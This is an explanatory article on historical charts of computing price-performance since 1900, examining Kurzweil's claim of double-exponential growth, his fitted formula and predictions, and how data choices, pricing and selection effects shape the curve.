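# Computing price-performance since 1900 and the claim of double-exponential growth

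## What does the chart show, and what would double-exponential growth look like?

Computing price-performance is the amount of calculation per second that a fixed sum of money buys. Since the 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil and others have charted its rise from the mechanical calculators of 1900 to modern chips. Their charts use a logarithmic scale, on which ordinary exponential growth makes a straight line, but the points seem to bend upward. Kurzweil took the bend as evidence of double-exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. This is a much stronger claim than the familiar one that computers get cheaper at a steady rate.

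### Dots, dollars and five technologies

The best-known version of the chart, in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), plots 49 famous calculators and computers. Each machine is one dot, with time on the horizontal axis and calculations per second per $1,000 on the vertical axis. A dot's height is the machine's speed divided by its price in thousands of dollars, so a machine that performs ten million calculations per second and costs $500,000 sits at 20,000. Nobody could have bought part of that machine for $1,000, but using the same unit for every machine allows an office calculator to be compared with a room full of electronics. Some later versions of the chart use a single dollar instead.

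Prices are in constant dollars, meaning they are adjusted for inflation to one stated year. If prices in general have risen tenfold since a calculator sold for $500, it counts as a $5,000 machine. Without this adjustment, early machines would look far cheaper than they were, and the century's progress would look smaller.

The dots fall into five groups by the technology that does the calculating. Kurzweil (2002), in *The future of accelerating intelligence*, listed them in order:

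1. electromechanical calculators, such as the machines that tabulated the 1890 United States census;
2. relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes, as in British codebreaking equipment of the Second World War;
3. vacuum tubes, which switch a current without moving parts, as in the computer with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election;
4. transistors, which do the same job in a small piece of solid material, as in the computers behind the first space launches;
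5. integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, as in every personal computer.

Kurzweil calls each of these a paradigm. The categories overlap slightly. A relay is itself an electromechanical device, as a reader pointed out on steve.blog, where the investor Steve Jurvetson has published updated versions of the chart since 2009. A 2009 talk on Stanford eCorner avoids the overlap by labelling the first group "mechanical devices". The labels don't affect the argument about the curve, since a dot's height depends only on speed and price.

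People often call the whole chart "Moore's law", and Kurzweil's 2005 book encouraged the habit by titling its version *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*. Moore's law itself concerns only the number of components on a chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) wrote that the cost per component was then lowest at about 50 components per circuit. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He based the forecast on five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*, and in 1975 he slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years. Transistor counts have kept close to that pace for more than half a century, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) shows.

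Moore's law covers only the last of the five technologies, and it measures the number of components on a chip, whereas the chart measures computing speed per dollar. Rearranging the same number of transistors so that a machine starts on the next instruction before the last has finished raises its dot on the chart without changing the component count. Extra transistors that add little speed raise the count but barely move the dot. Kurzweil preferred speed per unit cost because it captures every kind of improvement in a machine, including those that have nothing to do with shrinking parts. It also lets the chart begin in 1900, six decades before there were any chips.

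### Why a straight line means exponential growth

The vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. In the version from steve.blog's *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), each tick is a hundred times the one below it, and the chart spans 21 orders of magnitude (a factor of 10²¹).

On an ordinary axis, most of such a range would be too small to see. Suppose that price-performance doubles every year and is plotted on a chart one metre tall, with evenly spaced numbers up the side. Ten doublings multiply a value by about a thousand, so the value ten years before the end is about one millimetre high, and the value twenty years before the end is about a thousandth of a millimetre high. The curve looks flat and then rises steeply, and it would look the same whichever year the chart ended in. Jurvetson writes in a comment under steve.blog's *Moore's Law over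 125 Years* (2023) that people who see this apparent take-off are tempted to think something changed in 2000 or 2010, when the growth rate may not have changed at all.

The logarithmic axis removes that illusion. Growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line, because it adds the same distance each year. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, which is the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate. A doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, so a line that climbs 0.1 orders of magnitude a year corresponds to a doubling time of 0.301 ÷ 0.1, or about three years, and one that climbs 0.301 a year to a doubling time of one year.

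A line that curves upward therefore means that the doubling time is shrinking. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, drew only this conclusion from a similar chart of 150 machines. The double exponential is one of many curves that grow faster than exponentially (superexponentially), so an upward bend alone does not show that growth is double-exponential.

### Four candidate shapes

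Four shapes have been discussed most. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) fitted all four to long records of computing, storage and communication. In the formulas here, L is the base-ten logarithm of price-performance, which is the height on the chart, and t is the number of years since the start.

Exponential growth is the straight line:

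L = a + b·t

Here a is the starting height and b the yearly climb. The doubling time never changes.

Double-exponential growth is a constant plus an exponential:

L = c + k·e^(g·t)

This is what Kurzweil's phrase means mathematically. The slope of L is the growth rate. If the slope grows exponentially, then L, which adds up the slope year by year, does too, apart from a constant that depends on the starting point. The doubling time halves at regular intervals but never reaches zero. Kurzweil's fitted formula for the twentieth century has this form.

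The constant c keeps the choice of price unit from affecting whether growth counts as double-exponential. Switching the unit from $1,000 to one dollar lowers every dot by exactly three orders of magnitude, which changes only c in the formula. Without c, the same machines could follow a double exponential when priced per thousand dollars but not when priced per dollar.

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date T:

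L = a − n·log₁₀(1 − t/T)

As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero and L rises without limit. The doubling time falls linearly, reaching zero at T. The equation behind this curve differs only slightly from the one for ordinary exponential growth, in which the yearly gain is proportional to the current level. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) raised the level to a power slightly above one, (n+1)/n, and solved the equation. The solution still goes to infinity at a finite time, which comes later the closer the power is to one. No real machine can follow a hyperbolic curve to infinity, so a hyperbolic trend must break down before T. Exponential and double-exponential trends have no such deadline, though physical limits may stop either.

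The piecewise exponential consists of two straight lines that meet at a break in year s:

L = a + b·t up to year s, and L = a + b·t + d·(t − s) afterwards

The doubling time drops once, at the break, and is constant on either side of it. This shape reflects a different view of the history, in which some event moved computing from one steady pace to a faster one. The economist William Nordhaus gave a reason to consider this view in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which reported "a major break in the trend around World War II".

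Double-exponential growth falls in the narrow gap between exponential and hyperbolic growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) analyzes these kinds of growth in models where AI speeds up AI research, but the mathematics is general. If the yearly gain is proportional to the current level A, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to A times the logarithm of A, growth is double exponential, and the level stays finite at every date. If it is proportional to A raised to any power above one, growth is hyperbolic, and the level reaches infinity in finite time.

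Growth can also be faster than exponential without being double-exponential. Ord notes that growth rates that keep rising by equal steps, such as 10%, 20% and 30% in successive periods, produce only an exponential of t squared, which is a parabola on the chart. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of eight centuries of small arms, tried exponentials of t squared and t cubed alongside Kurzweil's double exponential. On the chart, all of these look like lines that bend upward.

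### The same start, fifty and a hundred years on

An invented example makes the differences concrete. Let $1,000 buy one calculation per second in year 0, so that every curve starts at L = 0. Let all four start with a climb of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, a doubling time of three years. The exponential keeps that pace for good. Each of the other three is set so that its growth rate in year 50 is twice what it was at the start, for a doubling time of a year and a half. The formulas are then:

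- exponential: L = 0.1·t
- double exponential: L = −7.21 + 7.21·2^(t/50)
- hyperbolic: L = −23.03·log₁₀(1 − t/100)
- piecewise exponential: L = 0.1·t up to year 25, then 2.5 + 0.2·(t − 25)

The table gives L, the number of orders of magnitude gained since year 0.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | Piecewise exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
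| 75 | 7.5 | 13.2 | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 21.6 | infinite | 17.5 |

After 50 years the three accelerating curves are close together. $1,000 buys about 16 million calculations per second on the double exponential, 9 million on the hyperbola and 32 million on the two joined lines. The highest figure is less than four times the lowest, which is a small gap on a chart that covers seven orders of magnitude. Real machines of the same period also scatter around any trend, so it would be very hard to tell from 50 years of such data which curve had produced them.

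The plain exponential seems easier to rule out, partly because it is held to the starting growth rate and so falls behind by a factor of roughly a hundred or more by year 50. An analyst would instead fit the line to all the data. On a log scale, a straight line from the double exponential's first point to its value in year 50 differs from the curve between those points by a factor of about four at most. Even the bend can therefore be hard to establish over a few decades, and a century of data is much more useful than half a century.

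By year 100, the double exponential is about 14,000 times as high as the joined lines and more than 400 billion times as high as the original exponential, and the hyperbola has gone to infinity. At year 75, though, the hyperbola and the double exponential are within a factor of five of each other, so twenty-five more years of data would not have done much to distinguish them.

Nagy and colleagues found the same thing in real records. Their fitted curves were "clustered tightly" over the years for which they had data, while the extrapolations "diverge wildly". The choice of formula therefore matters little for describing the past, but Kurzweil's 2005 book also extends the curve to the end of this century, in a second chart called *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, and those projected values depend mostly on the choice of formula.

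Exponential and superexponential forecasts diverge within a few years. A forum post, *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), extended Kurzweil's curve from 2023 to 2030 and compared it with a steady exponential. The exponential gave about a tenfold improvement, and the superexponential curve gave closer to a thousandfold. The second figure looks too high. The post estimates the curve's doubling time in 2023 at 0.93 years, and seven years at that pace, with a little extra for acceleration, gives roughly a two-hundredfold improvement. When a commenter questioned the number, the post's author replied that the fit was by eye and the thousandfold figure was approximate. With the two-hundredfold figure, the forecasts differ by a factor of about twenty after seven years.

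## Who made the chart, and what exactly did Kurzweil claim?

Moravec and Kurzweil each drew a version of the chart, partly from the same records. Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, claimed only that growth was "faster than exponential". Kurzweil settled on a double exponential and published a formula that gives a value for every year, including years then decades away. The formula is the most precise form of his claim, and it differs slightly from the summary in words that usually accompanies it.

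### Moravec's 150 machines

Kurzweil says that he, Moravec and a few others noticed in the 1980s that computing power had been growing exponentially since long before the transistor. Moravec published data on this in *Mind Children* (1988), a book about the future of robots and human intelligence, and others used the data for years. The research group AI Impacts notes in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) that Nordhaus took much of the data for a 2001 study of computing costs from Moravec's book.

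Ten years after *Mind Children*, Moravec had a chart of 150 machines dating from 1900 to 1997. He printed it in his next book, *Robot*. Its vertical axis shows how many MIPS (millions of instructions per second) $1,000 bought. Students in a computer architecture class at New York University supplied the figures for 1987 to 1994. Under the heading "Faster than exponential growth in computing power", Moravec put the gain at a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. He added that the pace had been even faster since 1980.

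A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings and a millionfold gain about twenty, so Moravec's figures imply a doubling time of roughly four years before 1940 and two years in the four decades after. The four-year estimate is less certain because he measured the early gain against people calculating by hand.

Moravec (1998) gave more detail for the postwar period in *Power and Presence*, a preview of the chapter that contains the chart. He wrote that computing power doubled every two years in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the time he was writing. He summed this up as a fall from two years to one within three decades. In his figures, the doubling time stays constant for the first thirty years and shortens only in the last twenty. A few periods of constant exponential growth, each faster than the last, would describe these figures about as well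 as a smooth acceleration.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec attributed the later acceleration to the consumer market that microcomputers opened in the 1980s, fiercer competition, and workstations that automated more and more of the design work. The time needed to bring out a new generation of computers fell from two years at the start of the 1980s to less than nine months.

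Competition may also have caused part of the chart's upward bend in a way that has little to do with faster invention. Moravec noticed that the dots scatter less in the 1990s, and he thought the likely reason was that weak machines were leaving the market sooner. If so, the average dot would have risen faster even if the best machines kept improving at their old pace, making a curve drawn through all the dots steeper.

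Moravec's own forecast assumed that computing power would keep doubling at the pace of the late 1990s, so it didn't depend on the bend continuing. He estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS, and he expected machines that powerful to be cheap enough for humanlike robots in the 2020s. Personal computers costing a few thousand dollars had passed 100 MIPS in 1997. Closing the remaining gap, a factor of a million, would take twenty doublings, or twenty years at the late-1990s pace, plus a year or two to bring the price down to $1,000. Moravec saw only a hint in the graph that doubling times would get still shorter.

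### From a straight line to a second exponential

Kurzweil at first claimed a constant doubling time of 18 months. In *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001), the text of a talk he gave in June 1995, he described every calculator and computer since 1890 as lying on "an essentially straight line". He seems to have extended the popular figure for Moore's law backward, because that rate is far too fast for the whole century. Doubling every 18 months for a hundred years would multiply price-performance by about 10²⁰, whereas the formula he later fitted to his machines gives a gain of about 10¹⁴ between 1900 and 2000.

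He recalled in the prologue to his 2005 book that he was collecting data on computing and other information technologies during those years. In 1998 he wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in 1999. It contains a chart of 49 machines: five mechanical, three built from relays, eleven from vacuum tubes, twelve from separate transistors and eighteen from integrated circuits. He fitted them with a fourth-order polynomial, a flexible curve that can bend several times and isn't based on a theory of growth. The resulting curve was close to a straight line, with a slight upward bend.

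In that book Kurzweil suggested that the bend might come from two ordinary exponential trends acting together, or that there might be two levels of exponential growth. His main point was that exponential growth in computing began before the chip, and he noted that this held even if there was only one level.

Kurzweil later dropped this caution. In remarks printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he recalled that he had "expected to get a straight line" and had found another exponential. He told the same story in the 2001 essay, where he presented the second exponential as a finding rather than one of two possibilities. He used it as part of the evidence for the law of accelerating returns, his thesis that information technologies improve at an accelerating rate because each generation helps to build the next. The essay's chart also has 49 machines, which suggests that his interpretation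 had changed more than the data.

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the chart to a much wider public. In it, Kurzweil printed Moravec's version alongside his own as a similar result from a different but overlapping set of computers, and he thanked Moravec as one of the book's expert readers. The source lists for Kurzweil's historical chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, and for his chart that runs on to 2100 both include Moravec's online data table and *Mind Children*. The bend in Moravec's chart is therefore only weak confirmation of the bend in Kurzweil's, because an error in Moravec's figure for an early machine could have misplaced the same point on both charts.

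### Three years, two years, one year

Kurzweil claimed that computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. He used this wording, with small variations, in 1999, 2000, 2001 and 2005. In the 2001 essay, he gave the doubling time as three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year "now".

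If the doubling time was three years in 1900, two in 1950 and one in 2000, it fell by one year every half-century. At that pace it would reach zero in 2050, as in hyperbolic growth. Double-exponential growth would need a sequence like four, two, one.

Kurzweil did not mean the hyperbola. He wrote in 2001 that growth rates would remain finite, however large they became. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he considered equations that reach infinity on a fixed date and rejected them. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy, and he thought the record so far matched a double exponential. Three rounded numbers are not enough to determine which curve is right, so the verbal claim describes acceleration but is too loose to test.

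In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil also claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. This is a separate claim about how quickly new technologies replace old ones in general. The growth rate in his formula for computing takes more than five times as long to double.

The other statement is that the first MIPS per $1,000 took ninety years, whereas by 2001 the industry was adding another one every day. This vividly describes exponential growth but is not evidence for a second level of exponential growth, because the daily gain would also keep rising if the doubling time were constant.

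### The formula

The precise version of the claim first appeared in the 2001 essay, in spreadsheet notation, with the cell reference "A13" where the year belongs. The 2005 appendix has the same formula in ordinary mathematical type. With S for the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, it is:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The expression is easier to follow when written for L, the height on the chart, with 20.40 divided by 6.00:

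L = −11 + 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100)

The constant in this double exponential sets a floor at −11. The curve is 6 orders of magnitude above the floor in 1900 and 20.4 above it in 2000. This height, measured in orders of magnitude, grows by a factor of 3.4 every century, or about 1.2% a year.

The growth rate also rises by 1.2% a year, so it doubles about every 57 years. Kurzweil described this second level of growth as slow, but its effects are large because the growth rate was substantial to begin with. The last two columns of the table show how fast the curve is climbing in each year.

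| Year | Height on the chart (L) | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.0 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years | 18% |
| 1950 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 years | 37% |
| 2000 | 9.4 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years | 78% |
| 2023 | 16.0 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years | 114% |

The value for 1900 amounts to one calculation every 28 hours. The formula's value rises by about 5 orders of magnitude from 1900 to 1950 and by more than 9 from 1950 to 2000. It rises by another 6.6 from 2000 to 2023, more than it did in the first half of the twentieth century.

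The formula's doubling time for 1900 is 4.1 years, over a year longer than the "three years" of the slogan. The dates in the 2001 essay explain most of the difference. The formula's average doubling time is 2.8 years between 1910 and 1950 and 2.0 years between 1950 and 1966, so "three" and "two" are fair roundings for those periods. In the 2005 appendix Kurzweil described the first period only as "early in the twentieth century", which could lead readers to apply the figure to 1900. His "one year" is also somewhat short. The formula's average for the 1990s is 1.3 years, and its doubling time doesn't fall to one year until about 2015.

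The formula gives a gain of about 6,000 times from 1900 to 1940 and about 1.5 million times from 1940 to 1980, compared with a thousand times and a million times in Moravec's captions. These are close matches on a chart that covers so many orders of magnitude, as one would expect because Kurzweil and Moravec used overlapping data.

It is harder to judge how closely the 49 machines follow the formula. Kurzweil wrote that the twentieth-century data "matches" it, but in the appendix he gave no measure of the scatter and did not compare the formula with other curves. A double exponential has three adjustable constants, one more than a straight line, so it will nearly always fit the data more closely. A serious test is whether the fit improves by more than the extra constant would produce by itself.

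### The dates for 2023, 2037 and 2049

Kurzweil derived three dated predictions in the appendix:

- $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023;
- one cent buys the same amount around 2037;
- $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second around 2049.

The formula gives all three of Kurzweil's dates when rounded to whole years. It reaches 10¹⁶ at 2022.9. The second prediction is for one cent, a hundred-thousandth of $1,000, so it requires $1,000 to buy 10²¹, which the formula reaches at 2036.8. It reaches 10²⁶ at 2048.7.

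In his 2005 book, Kurzweil described the milestones in terms of brains, equating 10¹⁶ calculations per second with one human brain and 10²⁶ with the human race, which he counted as ten billion brains. The price of calculation has no bearing on whether this assumption is right. He also wrote in 2001 that hardware of this capacity was necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, since the software mattered too.

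Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing capacity changed. His 2001 essay gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in every connection. The lower of his 2005 figures is for reproducing what each region of the brain does. He thought simulating the behavior of every neuron and connection would need about 10¹⁹. Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS equals 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec estimated that robot vision programs need 1,000 MIPS to do the work of the retina, then scaled up to the brain, which is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

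Because the curve is so steep, even large disagreements about the brain's computing power shift the date only moderately. The formula passes Moravec's figure in 2016 and Kurzweil's most demanding one in 2031, so estimates that differ by a factor of 100,000 give dates about fifteen years apart. Kurzweil halved his estimate between 2001 and 2005, but this moved each milestone by less than a year, so the essay and the book could print the same three dates.

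The definition of a calculation makes the curve harder to check. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil noted that his figures for 2000 and later assume the simple operations of neural networks, which he expected to be at least a hundred times cheaper than an ordinary processor's calculations. The twentieth-century figures are for machines doing ordinary calculations. A hundredfold change should produce a jump in 2000, but the formula runs smoothly through that year, and it isn't clear how Kurzweil included the allowance. The 2005 appendix has the same formula without the note. If the curve includes the full hundredfold discount, $1,000 would not buy 10¹⁶ ordinary calculations per second until late 2028, nearly six years after the date in the book.

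## Where do the data points come from, and are they comparable?

Each dot on the chart combines a year, a speed and a price, and for older machines, whoever compiled the data often had to estimate at least one of the three. They also had to decide what counts as one calculation, what a rented or one-of-a-kind machine cost, and whether to include the wages of the clerk who pressed the keys. These decisions can move a dot by anywhere from a fifth of an order of magnitude to two or more. The total rise over the century is about fourteen orders of magnitude, so the rise itself isn't in doubt. The bend that would indicate double-exponential growth is subtler, and it depends on the oldest machines, which are the hardest to measure.

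### From price tag to dot

Moravec, in *Supplemental commentary for ROBOT*, describes the prices in his online table as "before inflation correction", so anyone who reuses them has to adjust them for inflation. The examples below show the steps, using three 1950s machines from *cpu performance*, John McCallum's list of computers from 1944 to 2003, and Moravec's 1990 figures for a cheap personal computer. American consumer prices rose about sixfold between the late 1950s and 2000, and by about a third between 1990 and 2000.

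| Machine | Operations per second | Price when new | Per $1,000 of the day | Per $1,000 in 2000 dollars | Height on the chart (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIVAC 1105 (vacuum tubes, 1958) | 4,950 | $1,555,200 | 3.2 | 0.53 | −0.3 |
| GE 210 (transistors, 1959) | 3,095 | $506,295 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| IBM 1620 (transistors, 1959) | 67 | $67,984 | 0.98 | 0.17 | −0.8 |
| Low-end personal computer (1990) | 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 760,000 | 5.9 |

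For the UNIVAC, dividing 4,950 operations by 1,555 (the price in thousands of dollars) gives 3.2, and dividing by six for inflation gives 0.53. The inflation correction lowers the 1950s points by almost 0.8 orders of magnitude and the 1990 point by only 0.1, so it makes the rise between them steeper. Price indexes are uncertain, but an index that was wrong by one percentage point every year would change the total growth over the century by about 0.4 orders of magnitude without changing the curvature of the trend on a logarithmic scale.

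The two machines from 1959 differ in price-performance by 0.8 orders of magnitude, although both used transistors. The GE 210 cost about seven times as much as the IBM 1620 and was 46 times as fast. This fits what the industry called Grosch's law, that a computer's performance rises with the square of its price. Kenneth Knight tested the law in the 1960s on a survey of 225 computers, and *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers*, a blog post, later reran the analysis. For commercial work on machines of 1950 to 1961, Knight found that performance rose with price to the power 2.18, and the blog post found 2.38. If the power is two, a computer that costs ten times as much is an order of magnitude higher on the chart. Anyone assembling the data who happens to pick large machines for one decade and small ones for the next will therefore change the slope between them.

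### An addition is not an average instruction

The simplest way to estimate an old machine's speed is to look up how long it takes to add two numbers. McCallum's rows appear to include these times, 560 microseconds for the IBM 1620 and 64 microseconds for the GE 210. At those speeds, the IBM 1620 would do about 1,800 additions per second and the GE 210 about 15,600, far more than the 67 and 3,095 operations per second in the table.

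The lower figures derive from Knight. He combined some thirty characteristics of each machine, including the times for various arithmetic operations and for moving data in and out, into an operation typical of scientific or commercial work. Counting additions instead would raise the figure for the GE 210 by 0.7 orders of magnitude and the figure for the IBM 1620 by 1.4. The two machines performed almost the same number of additions per dollar, so the IBM's lower figure comes mostly from the other characteristics Knight measured.

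Other datasets use different measures. Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) rated machines in bits per second, with a pocket calculator at about a thousand and the PDP-10, the standard computer for AI research, at about ten million. Moravec later switched to MIPS. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a 64-bit machine gets eight times as much credit per operation as an 8-bit one.

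For machines of the 1990s, Moravec relied on benchmarks, which are standard programs timed on many computers. He counted one point on SPEC92 as 1 MIPS, one on its successor SPEC95 as 40, and one on MacBench as 0.66. He gave these conversions in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), in reply to Anders Sandberg, who had objected that MIPS figures depend heavily on the benchmark and the chip's design. A chip with simple instructions may need several of them to do what another chip does in one. Moravec answered that his benchmarks usually agreed within a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. Sandberg accepted MIPS for lack of a better measure, and thought the flaw mattered less if the estimates were only meant to give the right order of magnitude.

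Nobody can run a benchmark on an adding machine, because its speed is the speed of the person using it. *The Progress of Computing*, an early version of Nordhaus's study, reproduces a 1909 report in which the manufacturer Burroughs timed trained clerks as they added long columns of numbers, by hand and with its calculator. The calculator made them about six times as fast.

Price-performance estimates for early machines depend heavily on the definition of a calculation. Suppose a machine from around 1909 sold for $250, or about $5,000 in 2000 dollars, and a clerk could use it to add one number every four seconds. It would deliver 0.05 additions per second per $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives about 0.00005 calculations per second per $1,000 for 1909, a thousand times less.

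Part of the gap is justified, because an adding machine can only add. In his preview of the *Robot* chapter, Moravec estimated that a general-purpose machine may need ten times the resources of one specialized for the task. A tenfold reduction would still leave the office machine a hundred times above the curve. Kurzweil must either have had a more demanding operation in mind than one addition, or have fitted a curve that runs well below a serviceable calculator of the time. If ordinary adding machines belong on the chart at their adding speed, computing made much less progress before the 1950s than the formula implies. The bend over the whole century would be sharper, and more of it would fall around the arrival of electronic computers.

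### Rent, one-offs and wages

Most customers of the 1950s and 1960s rented their computers. Placing a rented machine on the chart requires converting its monthly rent into a price, and no conversion rule is obviously right. McCallum's row for the GE 210 lists a price of $506,295 beside what looks like a monthly rent of $14,000, so the price equals about 36 months' rent. For the IBM 1620, it equals about 42 months' rent. These prices aren't round numbers, so they look more like calculated figures than list prices. Using five years' rent instead of three would lower a machine's point on the chart by 0.22 orders of magnitude.

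Knight avoided the conversion by recording how many seconds of machine time a dollar would rent, but he did not explain where he got the rents. The blog post on his data says he may have asked customers or manufacturers, and its author suspects that manufacturers' prices were very flexible. For a customer who paid a third of the official price, the machine's data point would be 0.48 orders of magnitude higher.

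Many machines from the 1940s never had a price. Governments and universities built them as one-offs, so whoever compiles the data has at most a construction cost. That cost includes the whole design effort, which a manufacturer would spread over many copies. A computer that takes $400,000 to design and $100,000 to build would cost $500,000 as a one-off, but $104,000 per copy in a run of a hundred. The one-off's performance per dollar would be almost 0.7 orders of magnitude lower on the same hardware. Pricing the early machines at construction cost and their successors at market price therefore exaggerates the progress between them.

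The operator's wages matter most for the oldest machines. A clerk had to enter every number into a hand-operated calculator, whereas a mainframe ran thousands of instructions a second once its operators had started a job. If a clerk's wages over the life of a calculator came to ten times its price, which is probably a low estimate, including them would multiply the cost by eleven and lower the calculator's dot by an order of magnitude. Including wages would hardly move the later dots. Leaving wages out is reasonable on a chart of hardware prices, but the chart then understates what people in 1910 paid for a calculation.

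### Babbage's engine and the IBM 7090

The best-known dispute over individual data points took place in 2003, between Kurzweil and the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Tuomi had argued that people had extended Moore's law far beyond the evidence, and he complained in the abstract that in the process "scientific facts have been created when needed". According to the economist Arnold Kling's summary in *The Pessimist*, Tuomi found that whichever version of the law one tests, the data tend to show a doubling time longer than the popular 18 months, perhaps closer to three years.

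In 2003 Tuomi criticized two data points in Kurzweil's chart, as Kurzweil quoted him. Kurzweil had placed Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine at around 1900, though Babbage designed it in the 1830s and never built it. Kurzweil had also priced the IBM 7090, a large transistor computer of 1959, at $3 million, while a historian put it at $1.6 million to $2 million. Kurzweil replied that removing both points would hardly change the trend.

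The arithmetic supports him for the IBM 7090. Cutting its price from $3 million to $2 million raises its dot by log₁₀(3/2), or 0.18 orders of magnitude, and cutting it to $1.6 million raises the dot by 0.27. On a chart printed at one centimetre per order of magnitude, the dot would move two or three millimetres. Kurzweil's formula climbs 0.15 orders of magnitude a year around 1959, so the correction equals between one and two years of progress. The gap between the two 1959 machines in the table above is about three times the larger correction. Both prices may also be right, since the cost of a mainframe depended on how much memory and how many tape drives the customer ordered.

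Correcting the error raises a data point near the middle of the century, which flattens a parabola fitted to Kurzweil's 49 machines. By a rough calculation that assumes the machines are spread evenly over the century, the larger correction to the IBM 7090 flattens it by only about 1%.

The Analytical Engine is a worse data point. The historian Doron Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, calls Babbage's calculating engines "vast but unrealised". The machine was never built or sold, so it has no measured speed or price. Its date is also wrong, because it is plotted sixty or more years after it was designed. It affects the bend of the curve more than the IBM 7090 does, because it is at the end of the curve rather than near the middle. Under the same assumptions, dropping a dot from 1900 that lies one order of magnitude off the curve through the other machines would change the bend by about 7%,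 which is noticeable but small enough that Kurzweil's reply still holds.

His reply doesn't cover errors that many data points share. If a compiler got the price of every machine before 1940 wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the bend in this simplified example would change by about a sixth. Removing machines one or two at a time would not reveal the error, because the remaining machines would share it. Wages are a plausible source of such an error. Counting them lowers all the hand-operated machines together and makes the century's trend look straighter, while crediting those machines with every addition raises them and makes the bend sharper. Only eight of Kurzweil's machines are mechanical or built from relays, so the shape of the chart's first four decades depends on a few debatable data points.

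### The slow machines that went missing

The choice of machines can skew the chart even if the figures for each machine are perfect. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, warned that "one has to be wary of data selection" in Kurzweil's plots, and credited the point to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Hal Finney, a software developer, had raised a more specific objection on 22 January 1999 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. One member had reviewed a talk by Kurzweil, and another had linked to Moravec's chart.

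Finney (1999), in *Re: REVIEW: Kurzweil talk*, used Moravec's remark about weak machines leaving the market to question Moravec's conclusion that growth was accelerating. The data points for the 1990s cluster at the upper edge of a band that had been consistently wide, so the acceleration could be "simply a selection effect". Finney thought that if the missing machines were included, the data would fit slow growth up to 1940, fast growth from 1940 to 1960, and a slightly slower but constant rate from then on.

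Suppose that the machines of any one year once spanned two orders of magnitude in price-performance, with the average one order below the best, and that over ten years competition removed all but the top half-order. The average would then be only a quarter of an order below the best, a relative gain of 0.75 orders of magnitude. If the best machines doubled in price-performance every two years throughout, the average would seem to double every 16 months. That would explain about two-thirds of the fall in doubling time from two years to one that Moravec reported. A smaller initial range would explain less, and this narrowing can happen only once, because a range that has already narrowed can't narrow much further.

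Finney's objection applies to the 1990s, the decade that mattered most to Moravec. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalled that data from those years showed the fall in computing costs had sped up. Even if Finney is right, the improvement is real for buyers, because the typical customer gets more for the money when poor machines are no longer sold. But it would then be a mistake to read the change as faster invention and expect it to continue.

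Kurzweil's chart has a similar problem because he chose famous machines. An early computer could become famous for being the first of its kind, even if it was poor value, while a later one was more likely to be famous because it sold well. This would lower the early points relative to the later ones.

One remedy is a record series, which keeps only machines that beat every earlier one. If five successive machines have heights of 1.0, 0.4, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.9, the series keeps 1.0, 1.3 and 1.9. Finney's missing machines don't affect this series, because they would never have set a record.

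A series of record-setting machines still depends on how many machines the records are chosen from, because the best of many tends to be better than the best of a few even when the technology is the same. If the machines of a period vary around their average with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the best of five will on average be 0.58 orders of magnitude above that average, and the best of fifty will be 1.12 orders above it. A list with many more entries for recent decades will therefore show some acceleration that comes only from the larger number of entries.

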